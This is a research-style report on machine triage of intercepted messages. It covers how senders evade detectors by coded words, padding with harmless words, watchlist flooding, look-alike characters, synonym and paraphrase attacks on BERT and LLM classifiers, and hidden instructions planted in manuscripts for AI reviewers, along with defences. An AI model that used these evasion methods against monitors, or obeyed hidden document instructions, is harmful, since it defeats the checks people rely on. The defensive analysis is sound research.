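The first number in each cell is for the prompt without a taxonomy, and the second is for the prompt with the new one. The new taxonomy gave every model its best F1 for both posts and spans. Much of GPT-5.4's gain came from trading more false alarms for fewer misses. GPT-5.4 did worse with two of the earlier taxonomies than with none, which suggests that an incomplete list of disguises can narrow what a model looks for.

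Finding the coded words in a post is harder than recognizing that the post is coded. A model can classify a coded post correctly if it detects a single sign of a code, or even if it relies on the wrong word. To score well on spans, it must find every coded expression and mark roughly the right words, and the coded posts contained almost two such expressions on average. Scoring the span boundaries more strictly or more leniently changed the results only modestly, so the larger problem was expressions that the model missed or marked wrongly.

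An analyst who relied on GPT-5.4's marks would therefore look at the wrong words about three times in ten. The model would also leave nearly four in ten coded expressions unmarked, sometimes in posts it had correctly selected.

Outside the main test, the gains were uneven. The new taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's post F1 by 12.1 points on Bluesky but only 0.8 points on TikTok, compared with the best alternative prompt. The researchers also tested the taxonomy on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews of restaurants and other places, from a dataset by Wan, Li and Huang (2026), *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. Using the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 recognised only 42% of the coded reviews, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 79%. Wan and colleagues had tested an earlier set of models and found that none was best at both precision and recall.

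### Ten coded messages in a million

Nearly half the posts in the main test were coded, but the share among intercepted messages would be tiny. That difference affects a detector's usefulness more than a few points of F1 do.

Suppose an agency collects 1,000,000 messages, of which 10 are coded. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would find 9 of them, but it would also select about 50,000 messages that aren't coded. Analysts would have to open roughly 5,600 messages for each coded one they found.

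GPT-5.4 with the new taxonomy found 77% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Of the test posts it flagged, 86% were coded. At the same rates, it would find about 8 of the 10 coded messages in the million messages and wrongly flag about 100,000 others, so fewer than one in 10,000 flagged messages would be coded.

For analysts to find one coded message in every ten they open, a detector with 90% recall can wrongly select at most 81 messages. Its false positive rate can therefore be at most about 0.008%, which is more than 600 times lower than 5%.

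Test collections seldom come near such conditions. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) looked for unknown dog whistles, expressions with an innocent meaning for the public and another for insiders. Its "realistic" collection had 7 million tweets, of which 1 million contained a known dog whistle. Even at that rate of one in seven, existing methods, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, scored only a few per cent on a version of F1 that favours precision. The paper's own system, which retrieves posts similar to known examples and uses a language model to help pick out the coded terms, scored 2 to 20 points higher across three collections.

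With a 10% false positive rate per sentence, an innocent message of ten sentences has a 65% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence. Fong and colleagues recognised this problem in 2008 and proposed selecting a message only if at least three of its sentences looked suspicious. They said that this would lower the false positive rate to about 1.2%. If the errors are independent, the correct figure is about 7%, and the threshold would have to be four sentences to reach roughly 1.2%. The rule would also miss any message shorter than three sentences, such as "The marriage is ready", which Zazi sent before driving to New York.

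Running the detector on fewer messages helps more. Suppose the agency first narrows the million messages to 2,000 involving addresses it already suspects, and all ten coded messages are among them. The same detector, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, finds nine of them and wrongly selects about 100 others, so one in 12 of the selected messages is coded. An analyst could read them all in a day. In that case, though, most of the narrowing comes from the suspect addresses, as it did from the handler's address in Zazi's case.

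### Codes these methods should miss

A replacement that reads naturally is hard for software to detect. Fong and colleagues give the example of "the results are quite poor" and "the conditions are quite poor", where even a person would struggle to tell which sentence contains the replaced word. They also explain that "wedding" works on human readers as a replacement for "attack" because both events happen at a particular time and place, and everyone involved has to arrive on time. A sender whose real subject has more in common with the substitute will write fewer things that sound wrong.

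A code used only once should also get past methods that depend on repetition, because it gives Skillicorn's method no shared vocabulary and a masked language model too few examples to learn from. A large language model can detect a code without repetition, but only if the context is strange or the model has encountered the meaning before.

Euphemisms that rely on private knowledge are even harder to interpret. A model can't work out the meaning of "what we had too much of at Tom's birthday" from that message alone, though it might if the agency had stored the guests' messages from the morning after the party. A stronger model will probably recognise more of the disguises in the TikTok and Bluesky posts, but it would still be unable to interpret a private reference without such context.

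These are inferences from how the methods work, since none of the experiments used a secret code between two people. The social media evidence may not apply to intercepts, because people who post publicly usually want strangers to understand them. Their codes therefore have to be guessable, and they spread until many users and probably the language models know them. Zhu and colleagues were not sure that the people in their data were hiding anything, since "pot" may simply be what members of a drug forum call marijuana. Intercepted messages can also contain transcription and translation errors, which look much like words that fit their context badly.

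The way researchers label social media posts adds a further bias. The annotators on the TikTok and Bluesky project could mark a post as coded only if they noticed the code. If both annotators missed it, the post went into the dataset as uncoded, and a model that also labeled it uncoded was scored as correct.

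## Padding a message with innocuous text

A sender can also leave "attack" in a message and surround it with harmless words. This can work against a classifier that adds up evidence, because it treats some words as signs that a message is irrelevant, and enough of those can outweigh a suspicious word. It doesn't work against a watchlist, which selects a message of any length if it contains a single listed word.

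### How harmless words outvote "attack"

The toy classifier had no negative weights, but real ones do. Naive Bayes, a method that many spam filters use, calculates each word's weight from how often the word occurs in relevant and irrelevant training messages. The score is the logarithm of the odds that a message is relevant:

score = log [P(relevant) / P(irrelevant)] + Σ log [P(word | relevant) / P(word | irrelevant)]

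The first term depends only on how common relevant messages are, so it is the same for every message, like the toy classifier's constant of −1.0. The sum has one term for each word in the message, and P(word | relevant) is the share of relevant messages that contain the word. If "attack" is 7.4 times as common in relevant messages as in irrelevant ones, its weight is log 7.4, or +2.0. A word that occurs in 2% of relevant messages and 3% of irrelevant ones has a weight of log (2/3), or about −0.4. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, even when the words are related.

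Suppose "grandma", "recipe", "homework" and "football" each have a weight of −0.4. The sender adds all four to "the attack will be tomorrow", which scored +1.5:

score = 1.5 − (4 × 0.4) = −0.1

The system no longer selects the message, although "attack" is still the message's strongest word by far. With only three of the harmless words, the score is +0.3, so the system selects the message and correctly highlights "attack". The analyst therefore sees either the right word or no message at all, so padding doesn't make this classifier's highlights misleading. A display that also marked words with negative weights might expose the padding in a message that scored just above the threshold. Padding can do more damage if it ends up in an extracted rationale.

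### Which words work

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much padding it takes to get spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both add up word weights, but maximum entropy sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate email as well as possible.

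In their passive attacks, the attacker guessed which words would help, while in the active attacks, the attacker sent test messages and learned which ones the filter blocked. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. The ranges come from four collections of English: news articles, written English, spoken English and online discussions.

| How the attacker chose the words | Test messages | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
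|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | none | made things worse | made things worse |
| Common English words | none | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words more typical of ordinary English than of spam | none | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| First useful words found by testing | 3,083 or 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Most useful words found by testing | 61,982 or 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

In the active attack, the attacker first changes a message one word at a time until the verdict flips, to find one that the filter only just blocks. The attacker then adds dictionary words to that message, one per test. Any word that gets it through must have a negative weight. The toy message with three harmless words is one such barely blocked message. Its score is +0.3, so one more word with a weight of −0.4 would take it below the threshold.

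The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary email, missing 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it gave some words much more extreme weights, so an attacker who found those words needed to add very few of them.

The filters were also easier to evade when Lowd and Meek set the threshold high enough to halve the rate of false alarms. Blocked messages exceed a higher threshold by less, so a sender needs fewer harmless words to get below it. An agency that sets a high threshold because it has few analysts would have the same problem.

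Adding random dictionary words backfired because a lot of spam in 2004 already contained them, so the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Common words such as "the" do little because they occur about as often in spam as in other email, so their weights are close to zero. Words help when legitimate senders use them much more often than spammers do.

An earlier experiment had mixed results. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, made thousands of copies of one short advertisement for anti-spyware software and padded each with 10 to 400 words. One filter, CRM114, caught every copy. Adding common words even tended to raise a copy's spam score, perhaps because some sequences of those words resembled spam.

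The other filter, SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. With 100 common words added, it passed 943 of 1,000 copies as legitimate and labeled the rest unsure. With 100 random dictionary words, it passed none but labeled 978 unsure. With 400 random words, it passed 858. So enough random padding can get a message past some filters.

Because all the copies came from a single advertisement, the experiment can't show how often padding would work on other messages. Graham-Cumming (2006) reports in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that critics also objected that the test emails had very little header information, which most such filters rely on. He had padded a short spam message with random words himself, and only 0.04% of the copies got past his filter, POPFile.

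An agency's classifier may respond differently to random words. Few of the relevant messages in its training data are likely to contain them, so it would probably not learn to treat them as suspicious. Random padding might then have little effect, at least until enough targets used it for the classifier to learn the pattern.

### Padding without feedback

The best results in the table depend on thousands of verdicts from the filter. A spammer can get them by opening an account with the email provider and checking which test messages reach the inbox. Graham-Cumming got them with a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. He had to send one user 10,000 messages to find a small set of useful words, and the attack fails if the user's email program doesn't load remote images.

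Targets of surveillance have no inbox to check to see how a message was classified, and testing would be dangerous for them even if they could see the result. The active attack starts from a message just above the threshold, and adding most words doesn't change its classification. An analyst could therefore receive thousands of suspicious messages from one sender before that sender had found a useful list of words.

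Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper on the theory, lists terrorism detection among the tasks in which people try to evade a classifier. It proves that if a classifier adds up a weight for each word present, an attacker can find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages needed stays manageable as the vocabulary grows. But the proof assumes that the attacker learns the classifier's verdict on every test message and starts with one message known to be blocked and another known to pass. A surveillance target would not see any verdicts and could only guess which messages would be blocked and which would pass.

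That leaves the passive attack. A target may need many more words than the attack's best results of 112 and 149, because each result comes from the best of four word lists, and an attacker can't tell which list is best without seeing the classifier's verdicts. The list based on news articles needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. The attack also used a public archive of spam to find words that spammers avoid, and targets have no comparable archive of messages that an agency considered relevant.

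The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often on padded spam. Their strongest active attack got more than 99% of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, the filter blocked about as much spam as it had before the attack.

Retraining is easier for an email provider than for an agency. Email users report the spam that reaches them, which gives the provider new examples, but nobody reports a message that triage missed. Analysts could instead add padding to relevant messages they already have and train the classifier on those. Retraining on fresh intercepts would be risky, since targets might have planted some of them.

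### Scoring the parts separately

In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) proposed a defence that doesn't need padded training examples. Their filter splits each email into parts, scores every part and blocks the email if any part looks like spam.

Splitting the padded toy message after "tomorrow" shows why this helps. The first part, "the attack will be tomorrow", scores +1.5 again. The second part, which has only the four harmless words, scores −1.6 − 1.0 = −2.6. The system selects the message because of its first part, however many harmless words the second part contains.

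Jorgensen and colleagues combined the parts as probabilities, so that an email is legitimate only if all of its parts are:

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In the toy example, the parts have probabilities of 0.82 and 0.07, which gives 0.83 for the whole message.

They tested four ways of splitting on 36,674 emails. The simplest cut each email in half. Another sorted each email's words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate email and neutral ones. The other two mathematically compared each email with the average spam message and the average legitimate one.

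The researchers then padded half of the spam with up to 500 harmless words. They set each filter's threshold to give 90% precision and measured its recall.

| Filter | Recall without padding | Recall with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Split by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split by comparison with averages (two versions) | 93.8% and 97.4% | 60.7% and 56.5% |
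| Logistic regression, no split | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Naive Bayes, no split | 98.4% | 50.0% |

The last column understates the effect of padding because only half of the spam was padded. Naive Bayes's recall of 50% means that it missed roughly all of the padded messages. By the same rough estimate, logistic regression caught about 15% of them, splitting in half caught about 37%, and splitting by type of word caught about 89%.

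Cutting an email in half fails when there is too much padding. If a sender adds 45 harmless words to a five-word message, the first half contains the five words and 20 of the harmless ones. Mixing the padding into the text also works against this method. When Jorgensen and colleagues inserted harmless words after every few words of the original, recall fell to 50.6%. Splitting by type of word was unaffected because it doesn't depend on word order.

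The defence makes the filter worse at ranking email without padding. Given a random spam message and a random legitimate one, the unsplit logistic regression filter gives the legitimate message the higher spam score about 2% of the time, compared with about 5% when the filter is split by type of word. Worse ranking leads to more false alarms or more misses. Because the researchers held precision at 90%, the table shows the effect as lower recall.

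Splitting each message in half would produce more false positives if the agency left its threshold unchanged. In the earlier example, an agency collected a million messages a day and wrongly selected about 10,000 of them, or 1%. If each half of an innocent message has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the errors are independent, splitting raises that number to almost 20,000.

A more drastic defence is to ignore harmless words completely. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this by discarding every part of a message except the one with the spam-like words. Padding then had no effect, but recall never rose above 75.7%. Harmless words carry useful information. For example, "attack" in a message that also mentions a goalkeeper is probably about football. A classifier that ignores "goalkeeper" to prevent its use as padding will send analysts many messages about football.

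### Long documents read by language models

A large language model doesn't give each word a fixed weight, so adding "recipe" doesn't offset "attack" by a set amount. Irrelevant text can still change the model's answers.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with harmless ones. They asked three small open models to list the harmful sentences by number. As the researchers added harmless sentences, up to a total of 200, the models found fewer of the harmful ones, and a larger share of the sentences they listed were harmless.

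The number of sentences a model listed nevertheless stayed close to the true number of harmful sentences. The model estimated the amount of harmful text fairly well but was poor at locating it. A triage system built on such a model might select the right document but highlight the wrong passage.

The kind of padding may matter more than the amount. In this experiment, the harmless sentences came from the same collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments as the harmful ones, so some probably resembled them. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested filler that was more neutral, and it did less damage. Accuracy at retrieving information from the text stayed between 96% and 99% with 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of this filler. Blank space did more damage, with 4,096 tokens of it reducing one model's accuracy to 36%, although half as much had no such effect. But a program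 can easily remove blank space before the model reads the document.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) also suggests that the content of padding matters more than its length. In its tests, irrelevant text made the model less likely to give the right answer, but this effect stopped growing once the text reached about 50 tokens. Moving the irrelevant text made little difference.

Average results can hide large changes in individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any test. But on the tenth of the questions where the padding hurt it most, its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the test. For Mistral Large 3, the largest such fall was 53 points. Gains on other questions largely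 offset these losses in the averages.

If triage works similarly, padding would be risky for the sender, because it might make the model select a message it would otherwise have ignored. Practising on a substitute model would not help much, because the questions affected differed from model to model, and on two of the tests the changes in one model were uncorrelated with those in another. Answers changed most on questions that a model was already unsure about, so padding would probably matter most for borderline messages. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. However, these were knowledge and reasoning questions, and the padding was not chosen to mislead the model.

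Scoring a document passage by passage still helps a weaker model find harmful text that padding would otherwise hide. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser showed Llama 3 one sentence at a time, it recognised 89% to 98% of the harmful ones, more than it found in long texts. But more than half of the sentences it flagged were harmless. When only 5% to 10% of the sentences were harmful, the model did slightly better overall with the whole text on two of the three collections.

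False alarms also accumulate over the passages of a long document, as they do over the sentences of a message. If each innocent passage has a 1% chance of being flagged and errors are independent, an innocent document of 50 passages has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once.

Splitting a message into passages can also separate clues that are suspicious only in combination. In his email, Naseer regretted that Sohaib couldn't come to the wedding but also told him to be ready for it. A model that processed those two remarks in separate passages would not flag either as strange.

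An agency could avoid some of these problems by using passage scores to select documents and then having a stronger model read each one in full. The passage scores would make it harder for padding to hide a relevant passage, and the full reading could remove many false alarms. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### Flooding analysts with watchlist words

The opposite tactic is to put watchlist words into harmless messages. If enough people do this, the system selects so many irrelevant messages that analysts have less time for the relevant ones.

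Since the 1980s, Emacs, a text editor popular with programmers, has had a command called "spook" that adds a line of randomly chosen suspicious words to an outgoing email. The program's source file, the Free Software Foundation's *spook.el* (1987), describes it as a tool for "overloading the NSA line eater". According to the GNU Project's *Mail Amusements*, the idea is that agencies will have to give up reading everything if lots of people do this, and whether or not this is true, "it at least amuses some people".

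Activists tried the same thing on a larger scale on 21 October 1999, which they called Jam Echelon Day. Echelon was the reported code name of a system that the NSA shared with its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts for intercepting communications. The organisers asked people to send at least one email with at least 50 suspicious words, according to a copy of the appeal on the mailing list Information Security News. The email didn't need to make sense, because the organisers assumed that Echelon only looked for certain words.

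There is no evidence that the protest affected the NSA. The agency declined to comment and nobody could count the emails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Protesters Give Cyber-Spies an E-Earful*. Duncan Campbell, who had written a report on Echelon for the European Union, expected the protest to fail because the NSA was used to screening out noise from its enemies. Many of the emails may never have reached a watchlist. US officials said the NSA had too few computers and analysts to intercept every email, as Loeb (1999) reported in *Critics Questioning NSA Reading Habits*.

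In principle, protesters could make analysts' work harder by sending many emails full of suspicious words. The analysts in the earlier example open about 112 messages for each relevant one they find. If protesters caused the system to select another 10,000 messages a day, that number would rise to about 223. But an email with 50 suspicious words and no coherent sentences is easy to recognise, so a simple rule could remove most of these emails. This would leave a small gap, because the rule would also discard any relevant message that contained such a list.

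Leaked documents show that analysts have struggled with too much material, which the documents mostly attribute to the agencies' own collection. According to a GCHQ slideshow quoted in The Intercept's *NSA officials privately criticize collect it all surveillance* (2015), an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but three hundred leads with ten interesting ones are "probably not much use". Flooding would make this problem worse.

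The best-documented case of a flood that disrupted collection was probably an accident and did not involve watchlist words. In September 2011 an unknown hacker took over the Yahoo account of an Iranian target and used it to send spam. The target's contacts included Yahoo groups with hundreds or thousands of members. According to slides from the NSA's *Content Acquisition Optimization*, the volume grew because the agency's systems collected the spam and then collected recipients' inboxes again each time they viewed them with the spam still there. The systems also collected the address books of some recipients who had added the target to them.

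After nine days, the NSA resorted to "emergency detasking", as Gellman and Soltani (2013) reported in *NSA collects millions of e-mail address books globally*. According to the NSA slides, it stopped collecting on the target's address at two interception points and dropped two other addresses at one of them. The flood worked because the agency selected by address and stored everything connected with it, whatever the messages contained. The simple fix proposed in the slides, keeping only the address books and inboxes that belonged to targets, would have reduced the volume going into one of the main databases by more than 90%.

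## Rewording a message against learned classifiers and language models

A sender can also reword a message without padding it. Unlike a code word such as "complex", an ordinary synonym or misspelling needs no secret arrangement, because any reader understands it. A trained model, however, may treat the new wording quite differently from the old.

### Why a synonym can change the label

If few of the relevant training messages contained "raid", its weight might be only +0.3, compared with +2.0 for "attack". The toy classifier would then pass over "the raid will be tomorrow":

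score = 0.3 + 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.2

The meaning has barely changed, but the classifier only learned which words tend to occur in relevant messages.

Larger models train on huge amounts of text and learn that words like "raid" and "attack" have similar uses, so swapping in a synonym affects them less, but they can still depend on a few words. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a Google language model that researchers often train further as a classifier. They could change its labels on long reviews by replacing a handful of words, and concluded that BERT, unlike a human reader, judged such texts by only a few words.

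### Changed characters

The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look identical on screen, but computers store them as different characters. If a sender types "attack" with a Cyrillic "a", the toy classifier has no weight for the resulting word, and the message scores −0.5. An invisible character in the middle of the word has the same effect.

Neural models are vulnerable for a related reason. They split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, where a common word is usually one token. In an example from *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025), the word "the" becomes six tokens when an invisible character follows each letter.

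*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect of look-alike letters on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, used as a detector of AI-written text. The detector flagged every test text before any characters were replaced. With 5% of the characters replaced, about 15 per text, it missed 13% of the texts. With 20% replaced, it missed 41%, and further changes made almost no difference. The sender has to choose only the share of characters to replace, so the method could be used without seeing the detector's output.

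In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), changing one carefully chosen character in each review lowered BERT's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adding a second model that guessed the intended words before BERT processed them raised accuracy to 75%.

These character changes can survive transmission. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, sent altered spam from a new SIM card to phones with anti-spam apps and submitted it to online spam-detection services. They used only changes that survived real delivery, and every system they tested was vulnerable. An agency that intercepts such a message would receive the altered characters too. The technique doesn't work in phone calls, because the transcription software chooses the characters.

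Invisible characters impair some large language models far more than others. Zhuo and colleagues inserted one after every character of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, while that of the smaller Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each original character, accuracy fell to 70.6% and 2.2% respectively. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise before solving the problem raised its accuracy with single insertions to 72.8%. These falls probably overstate the effect on triage, because solving a problem requires every number in it, whereas triage may need only the gist.

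The easiest defence is to normalise a message's characters before classifying it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a program that replaces look-alike letters using a table, standardises quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses extra spaces. The program worked well on incoming text. Applying it to the training data as well was a mistake, because it removed the altered examples the classifier could have learned from.

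Normalising misses any look-alike that isn't in the table. It also needs adjusting for each language, since converting Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would garble a message in Russian. A program could instead search for words that mix two alphabets. Hardly anyone types such a word by accident, so this check could draw attention to a sender whose substitutions are invisible to human readers.

### Replaced words

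*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that automates the search for synonyms. It first deletes each word in turn, much as a post-hoc explainer does, to find which words the classifier's confidence depends on most. In the toy message, it would try to replace "attack" first.

TextFooler then collects up to 50 close synonyms. It discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, according to an automatic similarity measure. If any of the remaining synonyms change the label, the program picks the one among them that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word.

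BERT-Attack, the method of Li, Ma and colleagues, works similarly but uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the context. The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers before and after both attacks, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Task | Average length | Before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% (357) | 10.6% (213) |
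| Positive or negative film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% (1,134) | 11.4% (454) |
| Real or fake news | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% (4,403) | 15.5% (1,558) |

In the fake news articles, BERT-Attack replaced only 1.1% of the words, or about ten per article. Both attacks had access to the classifier's confidence after every query. More recent methods, such as *LBA* (2026), need only the label and use fewer queries.

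Early success rates were too high because they counted rewrites that changed the meaning of the text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". In one film review, TextFooler had changed a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". When the researchers tightened the program's limits to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

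The stricter figure may be too low for people under surveillance. Morris and colleagues point out that some readers are working with the person who altered the text and don't mind if it looks odd. The recipient of a secret message is such a reader, but still has to understand where and when to meet.

Newer models resist these small changes much better. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptAttack, an earlier method that has a language model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase without guidance. PromptAttack succeeded at most 1.15% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B.

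### Whole paraphrases

Sultana and colleagues had more success when they used the models' own explanations to guide the rewriting. In their main method, one language model explains why the classifier gave a text its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth checks that the meaning is still similar. If the label hasn't changed, the process repeats for up to eight rounds of feedback. The attacker sees only the classifier's labels and needs at most about ten queries, while TextFooler made hundreds or thousands.

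| Task | Success against Llama-3-70B | Success against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Fake news | 100% | 65.5% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| Text-message spam | 63.5% | 51.5% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 47.4% |

Some of these successes are doubtful. The researchers read the rewritten texts and found that hateful comments had become less aggressive, so the new label may sometimes have been correct. Spam had often lost its links and phone numbers. Success was lowest for spam, and a plotter's message is probably more like spam than a hateful comment, since it is useless without its practical details.

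The researchers also tried three defences. The first used a language model to measure how unnatural a text is. When set to flag 1% of ordinary texts, it missed at least 91% of the texts from the main method, which read naturally. The second prompted a language model to identify manipulated texts. It missed at least 95% of them and wrongly flagged 6% to 31% of ordinary texts. The third paraphrased each text again before classifying it, which restored the right label in 1% to 25% of cases.

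Many real systems have several stages. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on four systems that check political claims by searching for evidence and then deciding whether each claim is true. One AI agent rewrote the claim, and another improved the first agent's instructions after each failure. The agents had ten queries per claim and saw only a true-or-false verdict. The table also shows the best result from four older attacks that change words or characters, and the agents' success after GPT-4o simplified each rewritten claim.

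| System | Finds evidence by | Older attacks | Agents | Agents, after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | live web search | 1.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ICL | Google search | 3.9% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | Google search | 2.2% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | matching words | 26.6% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

ClaimBuster did badly because it often found no evidence for a reworded claim, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. An agency that uses a watchlist to decide which messages a language model will process would have the same weakness, because even a very good model can't select a message it never receives.

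Successful rewrites were longer and harder to read, and often added hedges such as "might" and "reportedly". Hedges make a claim more cautious, so some rewrites arguably no longer made the same claim. Simplifying the text partly undoes these changes, which helps explain why it cut the agents' success by 40% to 65%. But the agents apparently wrote these claims without the simplifier in place, and they might do better if they could adapt to it.

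A text's tone can influence other judgements by language models. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting scientific papers without changing their content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average.

### Arabic messages and training on altered text

An agency that classifies foreign-language messages directly needs models that can handle how people write those languages. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) tested five BERT-type models that label Arabic tweets as positive or negative, then trained each one further on altered tweets and tested it again. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models, AraBERT and MARBERT, on altered tweets before and after this training. Their initial accuracy on unaltered tweets was 94% for AraBERT and 99% for MARBERT.

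| Change to the tweets | AraBERT | MARBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel marks added | 2% → 23% | 94% → 96% |
| Look-alike letters | 0% → 21% | 86% → 90% |
| Spelling from another dialect | 91% → 93% | 97% → 99% |
| Influential words replaced | 81% → 87% | 60% → 84% |
| Conjunctions replaced | 36% → 49% | 98% → 99% |
| Paraphrased | 14% → 52% | 14% → 62% |

AraBERT's original training text was mostly formal Arabic, while MARBERT's included dialects and tweets with mixed scripts. That variety seems to have protected MARBERT from odd spellings far better than the extra training protected AraBERT. An agency would therefore benefit from choosing a model whose original training text resembles the messages it collects.

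Respelling tweets in another dialect lowered the accuracy of a third model, CaMeLBERT, from 95% to 64%. People write in dialect every day, so a classifier could miss relevant messages from senders who weren't trying to hide anything.

Alajmi and colleagues used SHAP to choose which words and conjunctions to replace, so they needed the model's scores, but they do not report how many queries they made. They also tailored the character changes to each model, but used one set of paraphrased tweets against all five models.

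The paraphrase results look suspicious. In the researchers' example, a sentence about a friend who comforts you in hard times loses the part about comfort, and perhaps its positive sentiment too. But lost sentiment alone would not explain accuracy of 14%, because a model with no sentiment to go on should be right about half the time if the two labels are equally common. Accuracy this low suggests that many paraphrases reversed the sentiment, or that the researchers kept mainly those that fooled a model.

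The extra training reduced accuracy on ordinary tweets by one or two percentage points and added 25% to 40% to training time. It protects mainly against the kinds of change it includes. In Salman and colleagues' tests on spam, the benefit carried over almost completely to similar changes but much less to look-alike letters. Normalising can deal with many of those letters, so the two defences complement each other.

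### Rewording without seeing the verdict

The agents that attacked the fact-checking systems had up to ten attempts at each claim and could stop as soon as the verdict changed. Even without the second agent's advice, they succeeded 15% to 36% of the time against the three modern systems. A surveillance target could generate ten versions of a message just as easily, but would have to pick one without knowing which, if any, would evade detection.

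The target could test reworded versions of a message on a substitute model. Sultana and colleagues took texts that had fooled GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B and tried them on other classifiers, and 68% to 100% of the texts fooled those too. For text-message spam, 51.5% of the rewrites fooled GPT-4o and 86% of those also fooled a second classifier, so about 44% of all the rewrites would have got past both. The second classifier also missed about 10% of spam that had not been altered.

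Attacks that replace words transferred much less well. The older attacks in Bethany and colleagues' experiment need confidence scores, so they could work only on a substitute model, and they fooled the modern systems less than 4% of the time. They were also limited to ten queries, and their rewordings had to pass strict checks on meaning.

Paraphrases therefore seem the better option for a sender who gets no feedback, but Sultana and colleagues' substitute performed the same task as the final classifier. A target of collection doesn't know what an agency's model is meant to detect, and a message that no longer looks like a threat might still match a question about travel or money.

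An agency can make substitutes less useful by running several different models. Salman and colleagues recommend combining models that split text into tokens differently, and treating a message as spam even if only a minority of the models flag it. This caught more altered spam but raised more false alarms. False alarms add up across models, as they do across the parts of a split message.

### Instructions hidden in a document

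A language model receives its task and the document as text, so it may follow an instruction written in the document, such as a request to call the document harmless. In July 2025, Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* found 18 scientific manuscripts with instructions for AI reviewers in white or tiny type, most of them asking for a positive review. It is unclear how well they worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one, but the model ignored part of the request and would have praised the paper anyway. In Sultana and colleagues' tests, inserted instructions succeeded 38% to 100% of the time against Llama-3-70B but at most 6% of the time against GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to give priority to the operator's instructions. The attacker also has to know what question the model is answering. Such instructions are easy to catch if someone looks for them. A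 language model asked to check for them found every one, with no false alarms. To find hidden type, Lin suggests comparing the text in the file with the text that software recognises in an image of the page.

### Having a model clean the text and explain its changes

In *ExplainableGuard*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to repair suspicious text before classification. They prompted DeepSeek-Reasoner to look for odd characters, unusual words, embedded commands and shifts in meaning. It returned a cleaned text with a short explanation of its changes, and GPT-3.5-turbo then classified the cleaned text.

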